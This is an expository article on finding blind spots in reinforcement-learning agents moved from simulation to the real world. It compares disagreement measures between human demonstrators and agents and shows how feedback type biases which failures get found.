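# Finding blind spots in reinforcement-learning policies from human demonstrations, and how many human queries recover the lost reward

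## What a blind spot is and why the agent cannot see it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers often train the agent in a simulator, where mistakes do little harm, before using it in the real world. If the simulator leaves out something important, the agent can make serious mistakes in the real world without detecting that anything is wrong. Blind-spot detection is a method for locating such mistakes in advance. A human who perceives more than the agent either performs the task or watches the agent perform it, and a learning program uses their disagreements to learn where the agent is likely to fail. The agent can then ask for help in those situations and act alone in others.

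Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues formulated the problem and proposed a first solution in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They tested it on two small video games, using a program in place of the human. The lost reward the method recovers and the human effort it requires both depend on how a blind spot is defined.

### States, actions and Q-values

A state describes the situation at one moment, usually as a list of numbers. For a car, it might include the car's speed, its lane, and the size and colour of nearby vehicles. In each state the agent picks an action, such as braking or changing lane. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number the designers use to score the result. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that picks the action, so $\pi(s)$ is the action the agent takes in state $s$.

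Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. That is different from grabbing the largest reward available right now, since braking costs a little time at once and may prevent a collision three seconds later. The Q-value captures the difference. It is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on:

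$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T} R(s_k,a_k) \;\middle|\; s_t=s,\; a_t=a,\; \text{then follow } \pi\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward function and $T$ is the last step of the run. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines an optimal policy as one that does at least as well as every other policy from every state. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q-value under an optimal policy, and the gap between its Q-value and that of another action is the expected reward lost by choosing the other action. If pulling over has a Q-value of 40 and driving on has a Q-value of 15, the agent loses 25 units of expected reward by driving on, even if it plays perfectly afterwards.

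All this assumes that the agent observes the whole state, which makes the problem a Markov decision process. If the agent's observations may leave out part of the true state, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, which is much harder. An agent can move from the first kind of problem to the second just by leaving the simulator. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), the longer journal version of the work, models the simulator as fully observable and the real world as partially observable, with the same agent acting in both.

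### The ambulance and the white car

The 2018 paper illustrates the problem with a driving simulator that teaches a car to steer, turn and stop but contains no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car keeps driving when it should pull over for a nearby ambulance. The journal version adds that the agent cannot tell an ambulance from a big white car. *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, a news article from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), notes that such a car may lack the sensors it would need to distinguish them.

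More practice in the same simulator does not help. The simulator has no ambulances, so driving on past a large white vehicle is always the right action, and more trips would only reinforce that behavior.

Adding ambulances to the simulator would not be enough either if the agent's state still had no entry for sirens or markings. The policy would receive the same list of numbers for an ambulance as for an ordinary car, and a policy that assigns one action to each list must treat them alike. This is called perceptual aliasing. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) point out in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* that an agent that treats such states as the same cannot behave optimally, and that even the best rule for mapping observations to actions can perform very poorly.

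Estimates of the agent's uncertainty would not reveal its blind spot for ambulances. One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several copies of a model from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions differ. But every copy was trained on many large white vehicles, all harmless, so the predictions agree. Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that a limited representation makes uncertainty estimates misleading in this way, and that the agent makes the resulting errors with high confidence. Novelty detectors, which flag inputs unlike anything in the training data, fail for a related reason. They could flag the ambulance only by using the feature that distinguishes it from other large white vehicles, and the agent's representation lacks that feature.

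Memory can partly solve this problem. According to *Learning What to Memorize* (2021), an agent must store past observations, actions or rewards to avoid perceptual aliasing. This works when that history contains some information about the missing feature, so it does not help a car that has no way of detecting a siren.

### The formal definition

The 2018 definition distinguishes the true states of the world, $S_{real}$, from the states as the agent observes them, $S_{sim}$. Many real states map to one observed state. For example, a street with an ambulance and the same street with a white car are two states in $S_{real}$ but one in $S_{sim}$. The agent uses the policy $\pi_{sim}$, which it learned in simulation, in the real world.

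It also needs a judgement about actions. The acceptability function $A(s,a)$ equals 0 if action $a$ is acceptable in real state $s$ and 1 if it is not. In the experiments an action counts as acceptable when its Q-value lies within some margin of the best action's, though the definition allows any other standard. An observed state is then a blind spot, $B(s_{sim}) = 1$, if

$$\exists\, s_{real} \text{ that maps to } s_{sim} \text{ such that } A\big(s_{real},\, \pi_{sim}(s_{sim})\big) = 1$$

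In at least one of the real situations that look like this one to the agent, its action would be unacceptable.

The definition is strict because it ignores frequency. An observed state is a blind spot whether one in ten or one in ten thousand of the white vehicles is an ambulance. A single report of an unacceptable action is therefore enough to show that a state is a blind spot. Good reports can't prove that a state is safe, however many there are, because the action may be unacceptable in the next real situation that looks the same to the agent.

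Blind spots also depend on the judge and the agent's policy. A strict judge who accepts only the best action will find more of them than a lenient one who objects only to serious losses. If the policy changed so that the car always pulled over beside large white vehicles, it would handle the ambulance correctly but obstruct traffic beside ordinary ones, so the state could remain a blind spot for the opposite reason.

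The agent cannot evaluate the formula by itself, because the formula ranges over real states and the agent has access only to observed ones. The values of $A$ must come from another source, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues call an oracle. They note that in practice it could be a human or another machine with complementary sensors. For example, a camera can supply the colour that lidar misses, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can supply the three-dimensional shape that a camera misses.

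An agent can fail outside its simulator for reasons other than incomplete observation. The journal version mentions wrong models of reward and of how the world changes as other sources of blind spots, which the method could be extended to cover. Ramakrishnan's MIT doctoral thesis (2019) also covers the case in which the agent and the human both have rich perception but each attends to only part of what is there.

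### Catcher and Flappy Bird

Both test games come in two versions. The agent trains on the plain version, and a modified version stands in for the real world. Each modified version adds a feature that affects the reward but that the agent cannot observe.

| | Catcher | Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Move a paddle at the bottom of the screen towards a falling fruit | Fly a bird through the gap between two pipes |
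| Actions | Left, right, stay still | Go up, or do nothing and sink |
| What the agent observes | Horizontal position of the paddle; horizontal and vertical position of the fruit | Heights of the top pipe, the bottom pipe and the bird; the bird's velocity; its distance from the pipes |
| Reward in simulation | Screen width minus the horizontal distance between paddle and fruit | +10 for passing a pipe, −10 for crashing, +0.1 whenever the bird flies above a set height |
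| Feature the agent cannot observe | Whether the fruit is good or bad | Whether the pipe is copper or steel |
| Change in the "real" version | On the right-hand side some fruits are bad, and the reward then grows with distance from the fruit | At copper pipes the +0.1 goes to flying below a set height |
| Penalty | −100 for being directly under a bad fruit | −100 for flying high at a copper pipe |

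In Catcher, the left-hand side of the screen matches the simulation exactly, so what the agent learned works there. On the right, its training sends it straight towards the most dangerous place on the screen. In Flappy Bird, the simulator taught the agent to approach pipes high and swoop late. This is right for steel pipes, but copper pipes close to the ground can cause heavy wind, so the bird should approach them low. Flying high at a copper pipe once brings a penalty as large as the reward for passing ten pipes, or as a thousand of the small bonuses for flying at the right height.

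These test cases are simple, perhaps simpler than real ones, because exactly one feature is missing, it takes two values, and the designers know what it is. In Catcher, an agent that could read its reward during play and remember it would usually identify the fruit after one step, because good and bad fruit give different rewards at almost every distance. The policy in the experiments takes only positions as input, so the agent keeps chasing the bad fruit all the way down.

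### Why learn a map and leave the policy alone

Much earlier work used human feedback to retrain the agent. Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that retraining is the wrong response when the agent lacks the feature that distinguishes two situations needing different actions. For example, a car that can't tell an ambulance from a white car and is retrained to stop for the ambulance will also stop for white cars. They instead leave the policy as it is and train a separate classifier, the blind-spot map, which assigns each observed state a probability of being a blind spot. When the probability exceeds a threshold, the agent asks the human what to do.

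Catcher allows a rough check of this argument. Suppose half the fruits on the right are bad, and let $W$ be the width of the screen. An agent sitting directly under every fruit earns $W$ per step when the fruit is good and −100 when it is bad, which averages $W/2 - 50$. An agent that stops a short distance $d$ to one side earns $W - d$ when the fruit is good and $d$ when it is bad, which averages $W/2$, and it never incurs the penalty. So a retrained policy could avoid the penalty without querying a human. It could not get the rest of the reward, because collecting the full $W$ under good fruit while moving away from bad fruit requires telling them apart.

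The case for a map is therefore strongest where no single action is acceptable in all the situations that look alike to the agent, as with the ambulance on a busy road, and weaker where a cautious compromise exists. The two papers compare the querying agent's reward with that of an agent that never asks and one that always asks. They do not include an agent retrained on the same labels, which would have been a useful third baseline.

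Mapping an agent's blind spots requires a human who can perceive what the agent misses and answer before the situation has passed. Blind spots must also correlate with something the agent does observe. Otherwise, labels from visited states could not be used to predict blind spots in unvisited ones. Emergency vehicles, for example, may tend to have a recognisable size or colour. In Catcher, the correlation is built in because bad fruit falls only on the right and the agent observes the fruit's horizontal position.

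Once engineers know where the blind spots are, they can look for the missing feature and add it. The 2018 paper presents identifying blind spots as the step that makes such repairs possible. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (2020) goes further for classifiers, arguing that when errors come from deficient features, the learner should acquire new features rather than more labels.

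### From unknown unknowns to sequences of decisions

The idea grew out of earlier work on classifiers. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes known unknowns, inputs that a classifier gets wrong with low confidence, from unknown unknowns, which it gets wrong with high confidence. Its example is a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly in training, so the classifier may come to rely on colour alone, and it would then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. The standard way to reduce the number of human labels needed is to ask only about the inputs on which the classifier is least confident, which would miss every white dog.

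Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way to search for such errors by asking a human a fixed number of questions. Their method groups similar inputs and concentrates on the groups that yield the most errors. It works only if unknown unknowns cluster and the available features can describe the clusters. Otherwise, they concede, no algorithm would beat blind search. Finding failure patterns automatically is still difficult. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tested whether two families of methods could recover known failure patterns of large language models and obtained mixed results.

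The white dog's nose and whiskers were in the data, but the classifier failed to use them. The driving agent, by contrast, has no data that sets the ambulance apart.

Sequential decisions add two more difficulties. First, a classifier can be tested on inputs drawn independently from a fixed set, but an agent's states depend on its earlier actions. A paddle that chases bad fruit visits different states from one that avoids it, so the states that get labeled depend on who is steering while the human gives feedback. Second, a picture has one correct label, but several actions may be acceptable in the same state, so a human who acts differently from the agent has not necessarily shown that the agent is wrong. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give both reasons for not reusing the classifier method. They add that some real-world mistakes are catastrophic, so a search must prioritize rare blind spots.

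### Labels before deployment, queries during it

The classifier search requires one kind of human effort, measured by the number of questions, while the blind-spot method requires two kinds that are easy to confuse because the same person may provide both.

The label budget is the number of human labels collected to build the map before the agent is deployed. When a human supervises the agent and interrupts its mistakes, each step without an interruption also counts as a label, because the human is assumed to approve of it. The budget therefore includes every step the human judged, not just the ones they interrupted.

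The query rate is the share of execution steps at which the agent stops to ask what to do. It depends on the finished map and the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the agent ask more often, even if no one collects more labels.

A large label budget does not guarantee a low query rate. In one set of Catcher experiments in the 2020 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues held the budget at 50,000 labels and varied the quality of the demonstrator and the agent's policy. The query rate ranged from 9 to 51 per cent, or from about 90 to about 510 requests for help over a thousand steps.

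Labelling happens once, while queries continue for as long as the agent is in use. At a query rate of 10 per cent, an agent that runs for half a million steps will have made 50,000 queries, as many as the labels used to build its map.

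## Measuring disagreement between the demonstrator and the agent

Each label in the budget records a comparison between the agent's choice in some situation and the demonstrator's choice or opinion. Some comparisons are far more informative than others, but they also require more data. The crudest requires only a recording of the demonstrator doing the task, while the most informative require Q-values for the real task, which nobody has for driving on a real road.

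Suppose a car meets an ambulance and can pull over at once, slow down before pulling over, or drive on. The real-world Q-values of these actions are 10, 9.8 and −90. The demonstrator pulls over at once. An agent that slows down before pulling over loses 0.2 units of expected reward, and an agent that drives on loses 100, or 500 times as much. A useful measure should distinguish between these two agents.

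### Action mismatch

The simplest measure records whether the demonstrator and the agent choose different actions. An action mismatch occurs when $\pi_{sim}(s_{sim}) \neq \pi_{real}(s_{real})$, where $\pi_{sim}$ is the agent's policy and $\pi_{real}$ is the demonstrator's. The data consist of the states the demonstrator visited, the actions they took there, and the agent's observation of each state. Running the agent's policy on the stored observations shows what it would have done, so the agent doesn't have to act in the environment and no rewards need to be recorded.

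If the demonstrator is competent, a match shows that the agent's action is acceptable in that real state. A mismatch does not necessarily mean that the action is dangerous. Slowing down first and driving on both count as mismatches, but only driving on is dangerous. A map trained on raw mismatches will therefore contain false alarms, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues call action-mismatch noise. An agent using that map will ask for help it does not need.

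Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, define a blind spot by the reward that the agent's action loses. They cannot compute that loss outside the simulator, because demonstrations come without rewards or Q-values, so they rely on mismatches between the demonstrator's actions and the agent's.

### Asking whether the action was acceptable

A human can remove these false alarms by judging the agent's action directly, which gives a value of the acceptability function $A(s,a)$. To do this, the human must see the true state and know which action the agent would take. The human can supervise the agent as it acts, or finish a demonstration and then review only the steps where the agent would have acted differently. The review saves effort when the demonstrator and the agent mostly agree, but it covers only the states the demonstrator visited.

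The result is still a single 0 or 1. A human who tolerates small losses would accept slowing down first and reject driving on, but would label a loss of 30 the same as a loss of 100.

### Q-value gaps and the two oracles

The Q-value gap measures the loss itself:

$$\Delta(s,a) = Q_{real}(s,a^*) - Q_{real}(s,a)$$

Here $a^*$ is the best action in real state $s$, and $Q_{real}$ is the optimal Q-value function of the real task. In the example, the gap is 0 for pulling over at once, 0.2 for slowing down first, and 100 for driving on.

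Ramakrishnan and colleagues could compute these gaps because their "real world" was itself a game. They trained a separate agent on the modified version of each game, with the hidden feature visible, to obtain $Q_{real}$. They used $Q_{real}$ to build the oracles, the programs that stand in for the human judge. They computed the gap between the best action and every other action in every real state, then set the cutoff, $\delta$, at a chosen percentile $p$ of all the gaps. The oracle accepts an action if its gap is below $\delta$ and rejects it otherwise.

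A task with only ten possible mistakes might have gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 8, 40 and 100. A cut at the 70th percentile falls between 3 and 8, so the oracle accepts seven mistakes and rejects the three largest. With a cut at the 90th percentile, it rejects only the mistake with a gap of 100.

The lenient oracle uses $p = 0.95$ in Catcher and $p = 0.7$ in Flappy Bird, so it rejects roughly the worst 5 per cent of possible mistakes in Catcher and the worst 30 per cent in Flappy Bird. The strict oracle has no percentile and accepts only the best action. In the journal version, Ramakrishnan and colleagues say they chose the percentiles to give intuitive results, such as rejecting moves that bring the paddle too close to a bad fruit.

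A percentile cutoff ranks mistakes against each other but does not set how large a loss is tolerable. If the three largest gaps in the list of ten were 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, a cutoff at the 70th percentile would reject the same three mistakes, although their gaps would be barely larger than the accepted gap of 3. The ranking also gives every state equal weight, including states that no agent ever reaches. And a human supervisor has no sorted list of gaps, so we can't infer from the two percentiles how strict a real person would be.

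A mismatch is stronger evidence of a blind spot when the oracle is strict. A strict oracle judges almost every mismatched action unacceptable, so action-mismatch noise nearly disappears. A lenient oracle accepts many actions that it would not have chosen itself, which creates more false alarms and leaves fewer true blind spots to find.

### Comparing probabilities of actions

A person may act differently on two visits to the same state. Someone who pulls over at once half the time and slows down first the other half is being inconsistent about something that hardly matters. A single recorded action hides this, but a probability distribution over actions captures it. The usual measure of the difference between two distributions $P$ and $R$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

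$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{R(a)}$$

It is zero if the distributions are identical. It depends on which distribution comes first, and it becomes infinite if $P$ sometimes picks an action that $R$ never picks. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+R)$:

$$D_{JS}(P,R) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(R\,\|\,M)$$

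This measure of disagreement ranges from 0 to 1 bit when computed with base-2 logarithms. The agent's action probabilities come from its policy, but the demonstrator's have to be estimated, either from many visits to similar states or with a model of the human fitted to the demonstrations.

Divergence describes behaviour more fully than a mismatch does, but it does not measure the consequences of that behaviour. Suppose the demonstrator pulls over at once half the time and slows down first the other half. The first agent always pulls over at once. The second pulls over at once 50 per cent of the time, slows down first 45 per cent of the time and drives on 5 per cent of the time. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the demonstrator is 0.31 bits for the first agent and 0.026 bits, about twelve times smaller, for the second. Yet the second agent is the dangerous one, because it loses an average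 of 5.09 units per decision while the first loses nothing.

Divergence does limit the loss. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that if every reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected total rewards of two policies over $H$ steps differ by at most $H\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence (in natural logarithms) between the complete runs they produce. With 100 steps and a divergence of 0.02, the difference is at most 10 out of 100. But the limit grows with the range of rewards. For the ambulance decision, where outcomes range from −90 to 10, the limit is about 16, while the actual difference between the demonstrator and the agent that sometimes drives on is about 5. The guarantee is therefore weakest in tasks with rare, severe penalties, where blind spots do the most harm.

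In the original experiments, the oracle and the agent each choose one action deterministically in a given state. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then 0 for a match and 1 bit for a mismatch, so it gives no more information than counting mismatches.

### Steering angles and bet sizes

Mismatch doesn't work as a measure when actions are continuous, because two drivers almost never turn the wheel to exactly the same angle, so nearly every step would count as a disagreement. Recent work uses graded distances instead.

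Many policies for continuous control output a mean action, such as a steering angle, and a spread around it. If both policies use normal distributions with the same independent spread $\sigma_i$ in each dimension $i$, the KL divergence simplifies to

$$D_{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(\mu_i - \mu_i')^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\mu_i'$ are the two mean actions. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) averages this quantity over a stored set of states to measure how far one policy network's behaviour has moved from another's. A difference of 4 degrees in steering with a spread of 2 degrees gives a divergence of 2, and halving the difference cuts it to 0.5. Two networks supply their mean actions exactly, but a human supplies only the action they took. Putting that action in place of $\mu_i'$ still gives a usable score, which equals,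 up to a constant, how improbable the human's action is under the agent's policy.

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement using a distance between 0 and 1, tailored to each of five games. In its poker example, betting 90 chips instead of 100 is a small disagreement and folding is a large one, whereas an exact-match score would treat both as equally wrong. The paper uses this distance to test whether twelve language models could reconstruct 75 hidden game-playing programs by watching and probing them. The models reduced the initial distance by 34 to 72 per cent.

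A graded distance is fairer than a binary mismatch, but it compares actions and ignores their effects. A 4-degree difference in steering is harmless in an empty car park but may be fatal on a cliff road. A large distance does not necessarily indicate a mistake either, since two drivers may safely pass an obstacle on opposite sides. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) makes the general point that disagreement between policy outputs may reflect legitimate variety in behaviour, which makes it harder to interpret as a sign that the agent is in an unfamiliar situation. A finer measure of distance therefore does not remove the action-mismatch noise seen in the 2018 study.

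### How much the state matters

A different approach is to weight each disagreement by the stakes. The importance of a state is the difference between its best and worst Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If all actions in a state lead to nearly the same reward, importance is close to zero and a disagreement there can do little damage. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that researchers first used importance to decide when a learning agent should ask a human teacher for advice. The paper adds that importance changes during training because it depends on the agent's current Q-value estimates.

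Other definitions of the stakes can rank the same state very differently. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) defines a state as critical if acting at random would do much worse than acting optimally. In the ambulance example, the three Q-values average −23.4, so the expected loss from a random choice is 33.4. Some methods use the difference between the best and second-best actions, which is only 0.2 here, whereas the difference between the best and worst is 100. The ambulance decision can therefore rank among the most or least important moments of the drive, depending on whether the measure uses the worst mistake or the mildest.

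Multiplying a mismatch by importance has an obvious flaw. The score depends on the worst available action, even if the agent chose a different one:

| Measure | What someone must supply | Agent slows down first | Agent drives on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action mismatch | The demonstrator's action | 1 | 1 |
| Strict oracle | A judgement of the agent's action | 1 | 1 |
| Lenient oracle (cutoff between 0.2 and 100) | A judgement of the agent's action | 0 | 1 |
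| Q-value gap | Real-world Q-values | 0.2 | 100 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Both action distributions | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Mismatch times importance | The demonstrator's action and real-world Q-values | 100 | 100 |

The gap is the better measure when the real Q-values are available. Importance is more useful when the agent's action is still unknown, for example when choosing which states a human should inspect.

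The result also depends on whose Q-values go into the formula. The agent learned its Q-values in the simulator, so they don't reflect the higher stakes when an ambulance is present. Importance computed from them therefore has the same blind spots as the agent.

### Where the reward is lost

Gaps in single states add up to the total reward the agent loses. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ the optimal policy. The performance-difference identity states that

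$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The subscript on the expectation means that the states and actions come from runs where the agent acts. Lost reward is the sum of the Q-value gaps along the agent's own path.

The proof takes a few lines. Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest expected reward obtainable from state $s$, which is also the Q-value of the best action there. The Q-value of the agent's action is the immediate reward $r_t$ plus, on average, $V^*(s_{t+1})$, the best that can follow. The gap at step $t$ is therefore, on average,

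$$V^*(s_t) - r_t - V^*(s_{t+1})$$

When we sum over all steps, the $-V^*(s_2)$ from step 1 cancels the $+V^*(s_2)$ from step 2, and so on to the end. This leaves $V^*(s_1)$, the best possible total reward, minus the rewards the agent collected.

Researchers usually credit the identity to a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) gives it in this form, with costs in place of rewards. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version that doesn't require an optimal expert. In that version, the gaps are computed from the expert's Q-values, and some may be negative where the agent acts better than the expert. The identity also holds for an agent that cannot observe the whole state, as long as the gaps are defined on the real states.

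A mismatch count can be a misleading measure of lost reward. Suppose that over 1,000 steps an agent makes 300 minor deviations that each lose 0.2 units of reward and two mistakes that each lose 100. The total loss is 260, of which the two mistakes account for 200. Removing all 300 minor deviations would cut the number of mismatches by more than 99 per cent but recover less than a quarter of the lost reward.

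Frequency matters as much as size. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, study people who train an agent by stating preferences between its behaviours, but one step of their proof applies to any two policies that differ in a single state $s$. The lost reward is

$$\frac{d(s)}{1-\gamma}\,\Delta(s,a)$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends in the state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction $1/(1-\gamma)$ equals 100, roughly the number of steps that count. An agent that loses 0.2 in a state where it spends half its time gives up 10 units in total. So does an agent that loses 100 in a state where it spends one step in a thousand.

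A lenient oracle would mark only the rare mistake with a large loss as a blind spot. That may be the right priority if the large loss is an accident and the small ones are minor delays. But a map built from these labels can miss much of the lost reward. This is because a blind spot is defined by the largest gap among the real situations that look alike to the agent, while lost reward depends on the average gap, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

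### Counting on the wrong path

Demonstrations record the states the demonstrator visits, but the identity sums over the states the agent visits. For example, a 100-step drive might start at a fork where both roads are equally good for a skilled driver. The demonstrator always goes left, and the agent would go right. The agent would match the demonstrator on the left-hand road, but on the right-hand road it makes a mistake at every step and loses 1 unit of reward each time. The demonstrations therefore reveal only one mismatch in 100 steps, with a Q-value gap of zero, even though the agent loses 99 units when it drives on its own.

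Zero mismatches across all the states a competent demonstrator can reach would be reassuring, because the agent would follow the same path as the demonstrator. A single mismatch is enough to lead the agent to states the demonstrations don't cover.

There is an exact identity for the demonstrator's path. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) proves a form of it in which the states can come from either policy, provided the Q-values come from the other. Measuring the agent's loss on the demonstrator's states would therefore require the agent's real-world Q-values, which are the rewards that would follow if the demonstrator chose one action and the agent then took control for good. At the fork, this calculation would give the whole loss of 99. A recorded demonstration can't provide these Q-values because the demonstrator stays in control throughout.

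Some results connect mismatches to reward without Q-values, but they need strong assumptions. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the difference in reward between two policies using the probability that they choose different actions, which must stay within the same limit in every state. Two deterministic policies disagree with probability 1 in any state where their actions differ, so a mismatch in a single state raises that limit to 1, its maximum.

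Counting disagreements only in the states one party visits works better if the other party would visit much the same states. *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this assumption when choosing tips for human decision-makers. It scores each tip by the Q-value it would add in the states people already visit, and reports that following the tips did not substantially change which states they visited. The assumption is much less plausible in Catcher, because the agent chases bad fruit and a good player avoids it.

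Viano and colleagues study learners that can represent the expert's Q-values but perhaps not the expert's policy. They prove that any method using only recorded demonstrations may then need an amount of data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's behaviour. Asking the expert about states the learner itself visits avoids this. The theorem does not apply directly to blind spots, since an agent that cannot detect an ambulance can represent neither the expert's policy nor Q-values, but it does support collecting at least some labels while the agent is acting.

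In the part of their evaluation that compares ways of combining noisy labels, Ramakrishnan and colleagues weight each state by how often the agent's policy visits it. They do not also weight it by the Q-value gap, so a frequent trivial error can count for more than a rare disastrous one.

### Showing disagreements to people

People can also use disagreements to decide which of two agents to trust. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) presents Disagreements, a program that compares two trained agents and produces short video clips of their most consequential differences. One agent, the leader, plays the game while the program checks what the other would do in each state. When their choices differ, the program lets the other agent play on alone for a few steps, records the result, and rewinds to the point of disagreement. It then repeats the process with the roles reversed.

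To choose the clips, the program compares where the two agents end up. It rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, because the agents may have learned on different scales, and values a state by adding the two agents' ratings of it. The importance of a disagreement is then

$$\left|V(s^{L}_{+h}) - V(s^{D}_{+h})\right|$$

where $s^{L}_{+h}$ and $s^{D}_{+h}$ are the states the leader and the other agent reach $h$ steps later. Amitai and Amir chose this over a comparison at the moment of disagreement because two agents can each rate the other's action as poor and still end up in the same place. Overtaking on the left or the right is their example.

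They tested the clips on 74 people recruited online, who watched pairs of agents play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. The strongest agent averaged 110,000 points. Another, which was less able to perceive oncoming cars, averaged 55,000 and resembles the agents in the blind-spot studies. A third, with half the training, averaged 50,000. Some participants saw clips from Disagreements, and others saw clips from an existing method, Highlights, which summarises each agent separately by showing states where its best action is far better than its second-best.

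People who saw the disagreements picked the better agent significantly more often than people who saw the separate summaries, in all three pairings. Those who saw the separate summaries struggled, and some thought the strongest agent was indecisive because it hopped between logs.

The results were weaker in a second study, in which 45 people compared agents driving on a highway. Participants had to say which agent showed more of a given trait, such as keeping its distance. Disagreements did significantly better in one comparison, mostly because the other method's clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. It did somewhat worse on one question in the other comparison, though not significantly. Participants had no clear preference between the methods, and the disagreement clips did not make people more confident in their answers in either study.

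The Disagreements method is hard to apply to a human demonstrator, because a person has no table of Q-values and nobody can replay a real drive to see what would have happened. It also scores states with the agents' own Q-values, so it would rate a disastrous state as good if both agents had failed to recognize the danger. Switching which agent leads is easier to copy. Amitai and Amir do this because the leader determines which parts of the game the comparison covers. With a human and an agent, the human leads during a demonstration, and the agent leads when a human supervises and corrects it.

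## Which failures demonstrations and corrections reveal

A comparison between human and agent can expose a blind spot only if one of them reaches it. A skilled demonstrator avoids the states where the agent would fail, and a supervisor steps in before the agent gets far into them. In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured how much this matters by building blind-spot maps from five kinds of feedback. In Catcher, the maps ranged from almost useless to almost perfect.

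### Five kinds of feedback

Two of the five kinds use real states picked at random. In the first, the oracle judges whether the agent's action in that state is acceptable. In the second, the oracle gives only the action it would take, and the program records a mismatch if the agent would do something else.

Two more kinds of feedback come from demonstrations, in which the oracle plays a whole round. The program either treats every mismatch between its actions and the oracle's as a sign of a blind spot or has the oracle review the mismatches afterwards.

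The fifth kind is corrections. The agent plays while the oracle watches. If the agent is about to do something unacceptable, the oracle stops it and supplies another action, and the agent carries on from there. Any action the oracle doesn't stop is treated as acceptable.

| Feedback | What determines the states | What the oracle supplies | Action-mismatch noise | State-representation noise | Sampling bias |
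|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, direct judgement | Chance | A verdict on the agent's action | No | Yes | No |
| Random states, mismatches only | Chance | Its own action | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demonstrations, mismatches only | The oracle's play | Its own action | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrations with review | The oracle's play | Its own action, then a verdict on each mismatch | No | Yes | Yes |
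| Corrections | The agent's play, until the oracle interrupts | A verdict on the agent's action | No | Yes | Yes |

All five have state-representation noise, because the oracle judges the real state but the agent can only record that judgment under the state it observes. If the agent observes the same state for good and bad fruit, that state will receive conflicting labels no matter who supplies them.

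Ramakrishnan and colleagues concede that people would not give feedback on random states, and they include the two random conditions as a benchmark without sampling bias. Teaching a car this way, for example, would mean placing it in random traffic situations, some of them a moment before a crash. Demonstrations with review serve a similar purpose because they differ from corrections only in whose play determines the states, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that difference.

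### Two rounds of Catcher

A made-up example shows how the bias arises. The paddle starts three steps to the left of a fruit on the right side of the screen, where some fruit is bad. The agent always moves towards the fruit and stays underneath it.

If the fruit is good, the demonstrator does the same at every distance from three steps down to zero. If the fruit is bad, the demonstrator moves away at once. The program records mismatches at three, four and five steps, but none closer.

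Suppose a lenient oracle supervises the agent when the fruit is bad, and objects only when the paddle is about to end up directly beneath it. The oracle lets the agent move from three steps away to two, and from two to one, but interrupts the next move.

| Distance from fruit | Demonstration, good fruit | Demonstration, bad fruit | Lenient corrections, bad fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Not visited | Mismatch | Not visited |
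| 4 | Not visited | Mismatch | Not visited |
| 3 | Match | Mismatch | Accepted |
| 2 | Match | Not visited | Accepted |
| 1 | Match | Not visited | Rejected |
| 0 | Match | Not visited | Not visited |

By the lenient oracle's standard, the blind spots are at distances of one and zero, where the agent would move under a bad fruit or stay there. The demonstrations contain both observed states, but only with good fruit, so every label there marks the agent's action as safe. The only labels that mark a problem come from farther away, where the agent's action is still harmless. A map trained on this data would mark the longer distances as dangerous and the blind spots as safe.

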